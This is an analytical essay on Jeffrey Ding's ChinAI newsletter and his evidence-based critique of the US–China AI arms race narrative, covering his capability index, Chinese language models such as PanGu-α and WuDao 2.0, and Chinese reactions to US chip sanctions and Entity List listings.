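# Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI Newsletter and the Idea of a US–China AI Arms Race

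## The newsletter and the arms race story it questioned

ChinAI is an email newsletter in which Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates Chinese writing about artificial intelligence into English and comments on it. Ding started it in 2018 as a graduate student at Oxford and has sent it out roughly weekly since, reaching issue 361 in June 2026 (Ding, 2026). Over the same years, many American officials, executives and journalists took up the arms race narrative, the view that the US and China are in a close, zero-sum contest to lead in AI, with military and political dominance at stake. Ding has often used Chinese sources to argue that much of this view is wrong.

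### How the newsletter works

ChinAI grew out of Ding's research on Chinese AI. In 2017 he joined the Centre for the Governance of AI, a new research group at Oxford that was looking for interns, preferably ones who read Chinese. While writing the report that became *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), he kept finding long Chinese texts that few Western analysts had looked at. One was a 500-page book on China's AI strategy by the internet company Tencent and a government think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. As he recalled in the McKinsey Global Institute podcast interview *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, he translated parts of the book, emailed them to ten or so friends, got a good response and carried on every week.

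In most issues, Ding picks a Chinese text, explains who wrote it and why it matters, lists the key takeaways, links to a full English translation and ends with four recommended readings. ChinAI #184, from 2022, featured a magazine article on why programmers at big Chinese technology companies dread turning 35. The takeaways covered burnout, side jobs, and the joke that older programmers should report for duty as taxi drivers. The issue didn't discuss national power. Ding says he wants "slow news", and he deliberately picks unglamorous topics.

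He also disputes his sources' claims. For ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019), an anonymous contributor reported on a conference held by a research institute that the Beijing city government had set up. A dean there credited the institute with releasing the world's largest dataset for object detection. Ding found that the paper behind the dataset came from Megvii, a facial recognition company, whose researchers thanked the institute as one of three funders. He suspected that the institute's contribution was largely public relations.

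The project's premise is that knowledge about AI flows mostly from the United States to China. In April 2025, in the Future of Life Institute's *Inside China's AI Strategy*, another podcast interview, Ding said that most top Chinese developers are fluent in English and that the Chinese technology accounts he follows carry news from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind every day. Few American developers could follow Chinese news in the same way. The observation is older than the newsletter, and TechNode (2019) credits it to Andrew Ng, a former chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. Ding built on it in *ChinAI Newsletter*, reasoning that on many questions about Chinese AI, the people who know most are Chinese and already publish what they know in Chinese. An analyst who reads only English therefore misses some of the best publicly available evidence.

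Translation removes the language barrier, but someone still has to choose what to translate. Ding thinks finding a text worth translating is half the work, and he does it by reading widely and following what colleagues in China are debating. His readers therefore get what one well-informed person finds interesting, out of what Chinese authors are able to publish. Ding himself wrote in 2022 that newsletters with one dominant voice can do harm if they grow too big, and he uses part of the subscription money to pay other contributors.

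ChinAI has a specialist readership. It had more than 100 paying subscribers in late 2019 and passed 10,000 subscribers in 2022, about 180 of whom paid. Payment is effectively a tip, since everyone gets the same issues. Ding first wrote the newsletter as a doctoral student at Oxford, then during a fellowship at Stanford, and now writes it at George Washington University.

### Where the narrative came from

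Journalists helped spread the phrase "AI arms race". Ding's recommended readings in that late 2019 issue included *Scary China*, an essay by Yuan Yang, who covered Chinese technology for the Financial Times. Yang recalled that the phrase started to gain prominence in early 2017. She could not remember how it had reached English-language newsrooms, but she guessed that reporters liked it because it sounded scary, and scary things are considered important and therefore newsworthy. She thought journalists should take some responsibility for the result.

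Her dates fit the figures that Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding gave in *Beyond The AI Arms Race* in 2018. The phrase had fewer than 300 Google results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by the time they were writing. Such counts are crude, and Yang's account of the motive is one reporter's guess. The timing is still informative because newsrooms were using the phrase some months before the Chinese government published the plan that American proponents of the narrative later cited.

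China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued that plan in July 2017. In November Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet and head of a Pentagon advisory board, described it to a Washington audience. According to the think tank CNAS's transcript, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he summarized the plan as saying that China would catch up by 2020, be better than the US by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. He himself expected the American lead to last about five years, after which China might have caught up. The headline of Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) presented the 2025 date from his summary as his own prediction. By December a CNAS commentary, *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*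 (2017), said China had announced that it would lead the world in AI by 2025.

The Chinese text is more modest about 2025. In DigiChina's English translation, *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan' (2017)*, the 2025 target is for "some technologies and applications" to reach a world-leading level. China is to lead across the board and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The planners also admitted that China lagged developed countries and lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. But Washington did not invent the rivalry, since the same planners called AI a new focus of international competition, tied it to national security and wanted a "first-mover advantage" for China.

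The fullest case for alarm came from Schmidt and Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar of international relations, in the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, published in August 2020. They called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in commercial and military uses of AI and expected it to overtake the US within the decade unless Americans mobilised. Their evidence was broad:

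- Chinese consumers spent $50 through mobile payments for every dollar Americans spent.
- Chinese applicants filed 2.5 times as many AI patents as Americans in 2018.
- Chinese universities produced 1.3 million graduates a year in science and engineering, against 300,000 in the US.
- Chinese teams took the top five places in a 2018 international facial recognition contest.

Allison and Schmidt also pointed to China's government, which treated AI as a priority, and its population, which generated more data than any other. They conceded that patents vary in quality and that the US still led in advanced chips and breakthrough research. They thought China would have the advantage if the next decade was mainly about putting AI to use, and the US would if it was mainly about new breakthroughs.

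*Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, a 2019 version published under Allison's name in The National Interest, makes the military side of the argument most clearly. Allison argues that a fighter pilot wins by observing, deciding and acting faster than the opponent. AI can do this many times faster than a person, so every air force will have to adopt it, and the side with the better system should win. The leading country would also be the first to learn which existing weapons AI had made obsolete. Allison cited the First World War as a precedent, when Britain grasped what submarines could do only after a German one had sunk three of its cruisers in a morning.

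Congress had meanwhile set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), with Schmidt as chair. The executive summary of its 2021 *Final Report* contains the whole narrative. The commissioners wrote that China could surpass the US as the world's AI leader within a decade if trends did not change, that advances in AI build on themselves and so favour whoever moves first, and that the US government had to organise to win. They asked for $32 billion a year in non-defence research funding by 2026 and a lead of at least two generations over China in chips.

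Schmidt gave the 2017 talk, co-wrote the 2020 essay and chaired the commission, so these texts are not independent of one another. Fortune (2020) pointed out that he had invested in AI start-ups and held a large stake in Alphabet, and suggested that he and various politicians were stoking fear of China to win research funding. That is a reason to check the texts' claims, but it doesn't refute them.

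### Three claims inside the narrative

The narrative joins claims that can be true or false separately:

- **Parity:** China is level with the US in AI or about to lead.
- **First-mover advantage:** being first to new AI capabilities decides national power.
- **Zero-sum military contest:** one country's gain is the other's loss, and the stakes are mainly military.

Ding disputed early on that China had matched the United States in AI. Vanian (2019), in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, reported his view that English-language accounts exaggerated China's strength because they rarely compared it with anyone else's. For instance, China led in the number of AI patents and papers, but researchers outside China cited American ones more often. Comparing countries on the same measures, such as citations, chips, model performance and workforce skills, can settle this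 kind of dispute, though the answer can change from year to year. In the 2025 interview, Ding said that by late summer 2024 an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba was beating Meta's on many benchmarks.

By May 2026 his emphasis had moved to adoption. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* he attacked the assumption that China will win at adopting AI if its models come close to American ones. His counterexample was cloud computing, which Chinese businesses adopt at half the American rate. Allison and Schmidt had also thought that adoption might decide the contest, but they expected it to favour China.

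First-mover advantage is the claim Ding resists most. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration's effort to keep advanced chips from China was partly driven by the belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence would gain irreversible dominance. Ding told the Future of Life Institute that a small lead was fairly unlikely to grow until the other side could never catch up. He argued that rival countries tend to arrive at inventions around the same time, as several did with the first industrial generators.

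He was just as doubtful that a lead in AI would let one country disable another by cyberattack. His example was Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. The target site was cut off from outside networks, so the attackers needed a person to carry the program in, and they built a replica of the site to prepare. Ding cited Rebecca Slayton's calculation in *International Security* that writing the software was a small part of the cost. This argument applies only to isolated systems. For others, he relied on work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who argue that when attacker and defender both scale up their resources, the defender eventually gains more.

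Ding prefers to compare AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving and finds uses across many industries. Electricity changed the balance of power, but through decades of gradual adoption, and no country won by having it first. The commissioners had already rejected this comparison, writing that AI is "not even comparable" to electricity. A reader of the May 2026 issue made the related objection that Ding did not take seriously the chance of AI systems improving themselves very quickly.

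The objection has force. History can show how long earlier technologies took to spread, but none of them could do research on its own successor. Judging whether AI will break the pattern requires evidence about AI itself, such as how much of its own development it can carry out and how fast companies and armies can put the results to use. Ding accepts some of this. He told the interviewer in 2025 that he is not a technical expert and might be wrong, and he favoured preparing for the worst cases anyway. His argument has also changed. In 2025 he said that scenarios of runaway self-improvement made sense "in Google Docs and in speculation". A year later he discussed a product that OpenAI had built without any hand-written code, and pointed out that even a team of three engineers had to reorganise its work and, for a time, spend every Friday cleaning up after the AI. He expects whole economies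 and armies to need far longer to adapt.

Ding's objection to the military framing starts with the word "arms". The phrase recalls the Cold War, when each side could count the other's missiles and worry about a gap. Ding expects AI to become part of many military and civilian systems, with no separate stock of AI weapons to count. He told the McKinsey Global Institute that nobody would speak of an electricity arms race, and that people who talk about an AI race seldom say what the prize is. He thinks the prize is economic growth, because productivity pays for everything else, including military strength. The evidence relevant to this claim concerns where AI is used and what each country loses when the other advances.

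The narrative's proponents are more careful about its zero-sum claim than the popular version is. When a questioner pressed Schmidt in 2017, he would not accept that Chinese progress had to mean an arms race. Allison ended his 2019 version by urging the two countries to explore limits on AI together. The NSCAI's commissioners held that the US could compete without ending joint research or cutting off all technology trade, as the South China Morning Post reported in *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*. In the NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, they tied world leadership to having the most "resilient and productive economic base", which is close to Ding's position.

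Ding grants that the two countries compete and that each wants to be ahead. Both can grow richer from AI while one falls behind the other, and his academic work is about how that happens between great powers. But he denies that the two sides are separate enough for every gain by one to be a loss for the other. Perplexity, an American AI search company, offers its subscribers a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, and Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing has trained people who went on to work in both countries.

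He also thinks the narrative can lead governments into bad policy. He translated an article in which two Chinese think-tank researchers took Washington's official lists of critical technologies as proof of a coordinated national strategy. Ding knew the lists were haphazard and that different departments used different ones. He says American analysts make the same mistake about Beijing.

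## Ding's case that Chinese AI was overestimated, 2018 to 2022

Ding first quantified China's position in AI in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, published in March 2018. He disputed four common beliefs about Chinese AI, including that China was winning the arms race. His evidence was an AI Potential Index, a score from 0 to 100 that approximates a country's share of the world's total AI capabilities. China scored 17 and the United States 33.

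### The AI Potential Index

Ding started from four drivers of AI development: hardware, data, research and the commercial AI sector. For each, he looked for proxy measures with usable figures for both the United States and China, and he expressed every figure as a percentage of the world total.

| Driver | Proxy measure | China (%) | US (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production, 2015 | 4 | 50 |
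| Hardware | Funding for makers of FPGAs (chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture), 2017 | 7.6 | 42.4 |
| Data | Mobile phone users, 2016 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts | 13.1 | 26.2 |
| Research | Presentations at AAAI, a leading AI conference, 2015 | 20.5 | 48.4 |
| Commercial sector | Number of AI companies, 2017 | 23 | 42 |
| Commercial sector | Investment in AI companies, 2012–16 | 6.6 | 43.4 |
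| Commercial sector | Equity funding for AI start-ups, 2017 | 48 | 38 |

He averaged the proxies within each driver, then averaged the four drivers with equal weight. For China that gives (5.8 + 20 + 16.8 + 25.9) / 4, or about 17. For the US it gives (46.2 + 5.5 + 37.3 + 41.1) / 4, or about 33.

Ding called this a first-cut estimate and told readers to trust the relative sizes more than the exact numbers. The relative sizes also depend on his choices, though, as a recalculation from his own figures shows:

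| Version of the index | China | US | China as % of US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding's original | 17 | 33 | 53 |
| All eight proxies weighted equally | 18 | 37 | 48 |
| Without the data driver | 16 | 42 | 39 |
| Without the hardware driver | 21 | 28 | 75 |
| Commercial sector measured only by 2012–16 investment | 12 | 33 | 37 |
| Commercial sector measured only by 2017 start-up funding | 23 | 32 | 71 |

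The US is ahead in every version, so the ranking looks reliable. The "about half" figure is much less reliable, as the last two rows show. Both measure investors' money and differ mainly in the years covered. China's share of global start-up funding jumped from 11.3% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, and that one year is enough to move China's score by ten points.

Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of Baidu, had argued that data was the decisive input and that China's lead in it would outweigh its weaknesses elsewhere. Ding tested this and calculated that data would have to matter over four times as much as each of the other drivers for China to match the United States. That was a cautious figure, since his own numbers put the break-even point at about 5.2 times.

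Data also has the weakest proxy. Ding had estimates of China's future share of the world's data but no matching American ones, so he counted mobile users, which largely measures population. This count leaves out the data American companies collect from users abroad. Including that data would probably widen the American lead.

A bigger problem is that the index measures inputs. Ding's summary called the result a comparison of "AI capabilities", but his proxies measured chips, people and money, not what either country's systems could do. They also wouldn't have helped anyone predict which country would build good language models. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China's leaders did not yet see the potential of generative models either, and at the time thought of AI mainly as specific applications such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and industrial automation.

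### The 2019 testimony and the argument about data

Ding dropped the single score in June 2019, when he testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In the version published by a Georgetown University think tank, CSET's *China's Current Capabilities, Policies, and Industrial Ecosystem in AI*, he called "national AI capabilities" a fuzzy concept and cut it up in three ways:

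- by scientific and technological inputs and outputs;
- by layer of the value chain, from the foundation through the core technology to applications;
- by subfield, such as computer vision, natural language processing or predictive systems.

He concluded that China was not poised to overtake the US in AI technology and that the US kept structural advantages.

Ding's framework is a better tool than the index because it can show a country leading in one area and trailing in another. A year later, Allison and Schmidt would cite Chinese victories in a facial recognition contest, which are evidence about one subfield, and heavy use of mobile payments, which is evidence about the application layer. Someone using the framework can accept both facts and still deny that China leads in AI as a whole. But the framework has no formula for combining its parts, so the overall verdict depends on the analyst's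 judgement about which parts matter.

The following month, Ding also questioned two supposed Chinese strengths, workforce and data, in an interview with Fortune. He said that nobody had a standard way to count AI specialists, and that some Chinese workers who claimed the expertise held only associate degrees or technical certificates. China was known for a database of more than a billion facial images, but the FBI had access to over 640 million, and the US has less than a quarter of China's population. Ding also thought Western observers were wrong to assume that Chinese people don't mind giving up their data. They may have little protection from the state, but as consumers they worry about companies leaking or losing their information, and he expected AI companies to need better safeguards.

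His 2018 report gives more reasons to doubt that having a lot of data is a general advantage. China's closed internet keeps data in the country, but it also excludes Chinese companies from any cross-border data pooling. A new data protection law might end their easy access to users' records. Some future systems, such as robots that train in simulation, might also need less collected data.

Another, simpler reason is that data is useful for particular tasks. A billion photographs of faces will not teach a computer to write. China's enormous number of phone users gave Huawei's engineers no head start when they set out to build PanGu-α, a large Chinese language model released in 2021. In *PanGu-α*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) explained that they knew of only three Chinese text collections above 100 gigabytes, all too small for the job, while OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on 570 gigabytes of mostly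 English text. They had to filter about 80 terabytes of raw material down to 1.1 terabytes. Roughly two thirds of the result came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that OpenAI had also used.

### What the Beijing Academy added, and what a petaflop total hides

In ChinAI #73 (2019), the issue on the Beijing Academy of AI's conference, Ding doubted the academy's role in a dataset that Megvii had built and questioned its joint laboratories with companies. The academy planned ten laboratories and had set up two, with Megvii and the online retailer JD.com. Ding asked why those companies would not simply work with Tsinghua or another university, and wondered whether the academy brought anything beyond money and "some sort of coordinating power". He did not criticize its work on AI ethics and safety.

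These were fair questions about an institution that was one year old. But money and coordination mattered a great deal once models became expensive. In 2023 Ding and Jenny Xiao described the academy as perhaps the most prominent of China's state-sponsored AI laboratories and credited it with a series of breakthrough models. They thought its combination of state funds, company engineers and university researchers might suit large models better than ordinary research grants. In 2022, however, readers had found more than ten plagiarised sections in the academy's 200-page survey of the field.

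The same issue includes figures on China's dependence on foreign chips, taken from slides by Gao Wen, director of the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which the provincial government had opened in 2018. Two American brands, Xilinx and Altera, had nearly 90% of the FPGA market, and Nvidia had nearly 70% of the world market for GPUs, the graphics processors that most developers use to train AI. Ding added that the shortage extended to high-end sensors. A laboratory director who wants public money for Chinese alternatives has a reason to stress dependence, and market shares alone don't show how hard a supplier is to replace. Still, the figures are consistent with the hardware scores in Ding's index.

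Ding found Peng Cheng more interesting than the Beijing academy because it gave researchers access to computing power, which they lacked. Its CloudBrain system had a capacity of 100 petaflops, or 100 million billion calculations per second. The laboratory hoped to build a machine ten times larger the next year and let universities and small companies train models on it.

But he warned against reading much into such totals. Training a large model means splitting it across many processors, which must keep exchanging intermediate results. In a supercomputer built as one machine, fast links carry this traffic. CloudBrain's total seemed to include separate machines in Guangzhou, Hefei and Shenzhen. Processors in different cities would spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, which makes them poorly suited to one large job, though they can still run many small ones. The PanGu-α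 engineers faced a milder form of this problem inside a single cluster. Links between servers were slower than links within a server, and links between racks were slower still, so the engineers fitted a complete copy of the model into each rack to keep the heaviest traffic there.

Ding had been less careful about this in 2018, when he cited the country's 159 entries on the list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, against 168 for the US, as a sign that China could catch up in AI hardware. His guess about Peng Cheng held up better, as the laboratory helped develop PanGu-α and supplied computing power for one of Baidu's largest models.

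### Large language models

In 2021, people who argued that China had caught up in AI began to cite parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, instead of patents and payments. GPT-3, released in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, and Huawei's PanGu-α had 207 billion. VentureBeat ran the headline *Huawei trained the Chinese-language equivalent of GPT-3*, and Ding devoted ChinAI #141 to PanGu-α's origins.

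The parameter count was accurate, but it was a poor measure of how good the model was. Clark pointed out at the time, in issue 247 of *Import AI*, another AI newsletter, that Huawei had trained the largest version for much less time and on far fewer tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) than OpenAI had used for GPT-3. Ding and Xiao later reported that the team stopped after 40 billion tokens, having used about a fifth of the computing that went into GPT-3. Zeng and colleagues acknowledged that their models were "still under-trained" and reported that the model's errors were still falling when training ended. They showed that the largest version predicted unseen text better than the smaller ones, but they ran their main benchmark tests only on the versions with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters.

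They had shown that a Chinese company could train a model of this size on 2,048 of its own chips, with its own software. This was a considerable engineering result, but it did not establish that the model was as good as GPT-3.

Ding's broadest evidence on language models came two years later. For *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (2023), he and Xiao, a political scientist at Columbia University, examined 26 Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022. They aimed to include the most significant language and multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text), judging significance by parameter count and training compute. They recorded each model's developers, data, hardware, benchmark results and access rules. They also interviewed researchers at leading laboratories and read Chinese online discussions.

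Their main finding, that the performance of the top Chinese models was "not far behind" the best Western ones, was less dismissive than Ding's reputation would suggest. They based it on the models' size, since larger models usually perform better, and on results on English-language tests, such as a record that Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 set on SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark.

The size argument is the weaker one, and PanGu-α, from Ding and Xiao's own sample, is a counterexample. Several of the largest models were "mixtures of experts", which use only part of their parameters for each input, so their parameter counts are not comparable with GPT-3's. Ding and Xiao acknowledged that more training data may matter as much as more parameters, as DeepMind's Chinchilla model had shown.

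The sample is also mixed, including a small model that took minutes to train on a single chip and one from Microsoft's Beijing laboratory that could count as American. This matters little for describing Chinese research, but it makes a figure like "half of the projects discuss ethics or governance" hard to interpret.

The review is most convincing on particular cases, such as WuDao 2.0. The Beijing academy announced it in 2021 with 1.75 trillion parameters, and it became a symbol of Chinese strength in the English-language press. Ding and Xiao found that WuDao 2.0 was a family of separate models, that no paper clearly described the 1.75-trillion-parameter one, and that some comparisons with GPT-3 might not be like for like.

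They also documented Chinese developers' computing resources. The server maker Inspur used slightly more compute on its Yuan 1.0 model than OpenAI had used on GPT-3, so the best-equipped teams could reach that scale. Other teams could not or did not. Alibaba, for example, stopped training its PLUG model after 35 of a planned 120 days. Only three of the 26 teams said explicitly that they had trained without Nvidia chips.

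In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, a June 2023 interview with the magazine Asterisk, Ding said Chinese laboratories had taken one and a half to two years to match GPT-3. If anything, this understated the delay. GLM-130B, a bilingual model from Tsinghua University, is a good test because its developers trained it on 400 billion tokens and tested it in English. They reported on Tsinghua KEG's *GLM-130B* page that, as of July 2022, when GPT-3 was 26 months old, their model was 0.9% better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

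Ding did not think more computing power would be enough to close the gap. He said OpenAI and DeepMind could explore without having to hit commercial targets, while laboratories at Alibaba and Tencent had to make money and so tended to invest after someone else had shown that an approach worked. He noted that ChatGPT differed from GPT-3 largely because of InstructGPT, a method of training models on human judgements of their answers, and that he had seen nothing like it among the 26 models. He added that he might have missed something, and that the method probably depended on practical know-how that published papers leave out.

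### How the claims have aged

The delay soon shrank. In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through problems before answering, and let anyone download it. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which had appeared in preview four months earlier. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, from MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, describes China as closing in on the US in both models and applications. At the end of 2026 the strongest public models were still American, and the best Chinese ones were some months behind.

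This doesn't refute what Ding wrote about 2018 to 2022. In 2018, the US was ahead on nearly everything he measured except data and recent start-up funding. WuDao 2.0 was overhyped, PanGu-α was under-trained, and a lag of about two years behind GPT-3 is far from parity. People who said in those years that China had caught up were wrong, and Ding said so at the time with evidence others could check.

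One of Ding's claims was already wrong when he made it. He told Asterisk that open-source techniques, which help a technology spread because many people can improve it at once, "aren't available to Chinese companies right now". But in the same interview he said that the vast majority of Chinese researchers used American open-source software, and his review with Xiao listed GLM-130B as open source. Openness later became one of China's main strengths. MERICS says that heavy involvement in global open-source communities, combined with a protected home market, produced developers like DeepSeek.

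Ding's forecasts have a mixed record. In his 2019 testimony, he said China was "not poised to overtake" the United States in AI. That has held for more than seven years, if overtaking means taking a lasting lead. But he gave little indication that the gap could shrink to months, as it had by 2025.

His explanation for the delay has held up less well. Reinforcement learning, the family of techniques behind InstructGPT, was central to R1, so within two years of the interview Chinese engineers had acquired the know-how he thought they lacked. Ding was right that large companies with revenue targets would be slow to take risks, but he did not anticipate a well-funded start-up that could ignore such targets. DeepSeek also released a free chatbot, although he had expected censorship to steer Chinese companies towards business software because the government holds them responsible for their systems'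 public output.

Ding's 2018 forecast about hardware has held up best. He wrote that catching up in AI chips "may take a long time, if it happens at all". MERICS still counts limited access to advanced chips among China's vulnerabilities and says that hardware problems hold back wider use of Chinese models. China has nevertheless made real progress. Huawei's team trained *PanGu-Σ* (2023), the successor to PanGu-α, on 329 billion tokens, about eight times as many as it used for PanGu-α. Peng reported in *Recode China AI* that by June 2025 Huawei had used more than 6,000 of its own chips to train a 718-billion-parameter model, which Peng put in the same class as R1. The forecast is hard to score fairly because Ding made it before Washington began restricting what Chinese companies could buy. Those restrictions made advanced chips harder to get but also gave China a much stronger reason to make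 its own.

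## Chinese views of US sanctions, from Huawei to the October 2022 chip controls

Before October 2022, Washington restricted Chinese technology companies mainly through the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that nobody may supply with US technology without a licence. A listing isn't automatically a ban, because suppliers can apply for licences. The government created the list in 1997 to slow the spread of weapons of mass destruction and later made it a general tool of security policy, according to *Understanding the Entities Listing in the Context of U.S.-China AI Competition*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS.

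Chinese writers worried about foreign chips before Washington used the list against China's AI companies. *The Acquisition of a Chinese AI Chip Startup*, a 2018 issue of ChinAI, summarised two Chinese articles about the American chipmaker Xilinx buying DeePhi, one of China's best-known AI chip start-ups. One author reported that Chinese internet users were "filled with indignation", but thought Beijing was right to allow the sale. DeePhi had built on Xilinx's designs from the start, and the author expected more specialised Chinese chips to eventually replace Xilinx's type of chip. Ding wasn't sure he agreed with the author.

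According to the other, gloomier article, China had hundreds of AI chip start-ups, which spread talent and money too thin, and foreign companies had nearly monopolised the main types of processor. Many Chinese firms only adapted foreign designs. So China's dependence on foreign companies was public knowledge in the country, and many companies there were already trying to end it.

### Huawei, 2019 and 2020

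In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List for violating US sanctions on Iran. American companies needed a licence to sell to Huawei, and Google, Intel and Qualcomm soon cut off supplies, as Lawfare reported. The department let suppliers continue supporting Huawei's existing network equipment for 90 days.

Huawei's public response was defiant. Teresa He, the president of its chip design subsidiary HiSilicon, wrote that "our spare tires were all put into use overnight" (The Nation Thailand, *Huawei chip unit short-circuited Trump's sanctions. Then it got burned*, 2020). The spare tires were chips HiSilicon had designed over the years but Huawei had used only occasionally. They seemed to be enough for a while, and Huawei's sales rose 19% in 2019 to a record $123 billion.

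ChinAI #69, which a blog reposted as *Meanwhile, in Chinese 5G and Artificial Intelligence*, covers a 100-slide presentation on 5G that had gone viral in China. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, recommended it in an email to all employees on 22 August, three months after the listing. Its author, Wang Xiwen, belonged to the science commission of the Jiusan Society, a small political party made up mostly of academics and professionals, and used the slides to teach local officials and entrepreneurs. Wang explained how 5G networks work, described their uses in transport, medicine and factories, and compared the industrial plan Made in China 2025 with Germany's Industry 4.0.

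Ding's introduction doesn't mention the sanctions, and the slides are weak evidence about them. Wang was promoting 5G, and Huawei sells 5G equipment, so Ren had an obvious reason to like the slides. They are better evidence of how Chinese technologists imagined the technology being used. An anonymous contributor who translated half the slides was struck by how much they covered, from farming to the courts. The contributor doubted that anyone could run such a project by rigid direction from the top, and that doubt fits badly with the idea of a centrally planned race.

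Huawei's spare-tyre chips depended on outside factories, because HiSilicon designed chips but did not make them. Under the original listing, foreign factories could still manufacture its designs. As the Carnegie Endowment (2022) explains, Washington closed this gap with a "foreign direct product rule", which requires any company in the world that makes chips with US technology to get a licence before selling them to Huawei. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some US technology, including those of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made Huawei's best phone chips.

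The rule worked quickly. In August 2020 Richard Yu, who ran Huawei's consumer business, told an audience in Shenzhen that the company had "no chip supply" for its flagship phones, according to Fortune. A Shanghai economist told the South China Morning Post anonymously that Huawei had no domestic substitute in the short term, and that finding one would take generations of engineers and scientists. He's letter was accurate about Huawei's design skills but a poor guide to what would happen once the company lost access to a factory.

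### The Xinjiang listings of October 2019

On 7 October 2019 the Commerce Department added 28 organisations to the Entity List for their role in the repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were government bodies, mostly police. The other eight were companies: the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the facial recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, the speech recognition company iFlytek, and two smaller security firms, Meiya Pico and Yixin (Federal Register, 2019). The Chinese government had picked five of the eight to lead parts of its national AI effort.

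Researchers at Georgetown's CSET surveyed the Chinese reaction by searching Google, Baidu and the messaging app WeChat for related keywords between 14 November 2019 and 27 January 2020. They did not count articles, so their survey shows which positions Chinese writers took but not how common each one was. They also began five weeks after the listings, so they missed any posts that authors or censors had already removed.

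The companies sounded calm. In a letter to staff that soon leaked, iFlytek's chairman, Liu Qingfeng, wrote that "no power can stop us" and that the company had a contingency plan. Meiya Pico assured investors that it could easily replace its foreign components and made less than 1% of its revenue abroad. A Hikvision executive expected US sales to keep shrinking but said the supply chain was largely unaffected. Megvii's chief executive, Yin Qi, called the company "well-equipped for the fight" in a memo that the South China Morning Post obtained for *How AI and human rights have been dragged into the US-China tech war*.

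These companies had prepared for sanctions, which had been rumoured since May, and some had stockpiled parts. But they were also reassuring employees and shareholders, and Megvii had just applied to sell shares in Hong Kong.

Commentators with less at stake were more worried, and they disagreed about the long term. An article in the Securities Times, a state-owned financial paper, said that Hikvision could find other suppliers for its cheap products but warned that its advanced devices, and those of the AI start-ups, needed imported chips. The author also feared that Chinese companies might lose access to the American algorithms on which many of them had built their own, and concluded that China had "only one way to go", which was to develop advanced AI chips itself.

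Tie Liu, a technology commentator, predicted that the listing would force Chinese companies to buy domestic chips instead of Nvidia's, which they had chosen because they were better. Tie expected this to be "very painful" at first but eventually to help China's chip industry. Chinese chipmakers had struggled to win customers who could buy better chips, and the listing would stop some of those customers from doing so.

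Some views were more extreme, in both directions. TechNode (2019) found WeChat users who took the listings as a compliment. One wrote that many people would not have known about Chinese innovation without the Entity List. The China Project's *'Apocalyptic'* (2019), published in English three weeks after the announcement, described major changes already under way throughout China's AI community and warned that they would also affect American AI firms and venture capital in China.

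Ding's comment was more moderate. "There's a reason everybody uses Nvidia GPUs", he said in a Dow Jones report that The Gazette published as *Expanded U.S. trade blacklist hits Beijing’s artificial-intelligence ambitions*. He thought Chinese companies could switch to other chips, but that this would reduce their efficiency and profit margins. Tie had a similar view of the short term but, unlike Ding, also predicted that it would all turn out well.

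The following month, ChinAI #73 reported that, besides its computing cluster, the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen was building a code-sharing site, largely in case the US cut off access to GitHub, the American site that most programmers use. ChinAI's anonymous contributor doubted that the site would achieve much, citing Helen Toner and Lorand Laskai's argument that new AI software frameworks, the shared toolkits researchers use to build models, struggle to attract users. Researchers want to use the same framework as their collaborators, and frameworks with more users are usually better maintained. The contributor thought the same was true of code-sharing sites.

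The argument explains why researchers with a free choice would not pick a Chinese alternative. It is less convincing when they might lose access to the foreign one, because the alternative then only has to be better than nothing. Huawei trained PanGu-α with its own framework in 2021, but one company using its own software is far from widespread adoption.

### The October 2022 controls

The October 2022 controls applied to all of China. They required a licence to supply the most advanced GPUs to anyone in the country, wherever the chips came from, because of their role in AI. They also covered chip design software, the machines that make advanced chips, and components for those machines. The Biden administration justified the controls on grounds of national security.

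In the podcast episode *The AI ‘Race’*, Ding mistakenly said the controls on advanced chips applied only to military users, and the producers published a correction. According to Lawfare, the chip rule covers any person or organisation in China. The mistake did not help his case against the controls, because a rule that covers every Chinese AI company gives all of them a reason to want Chinese chips.

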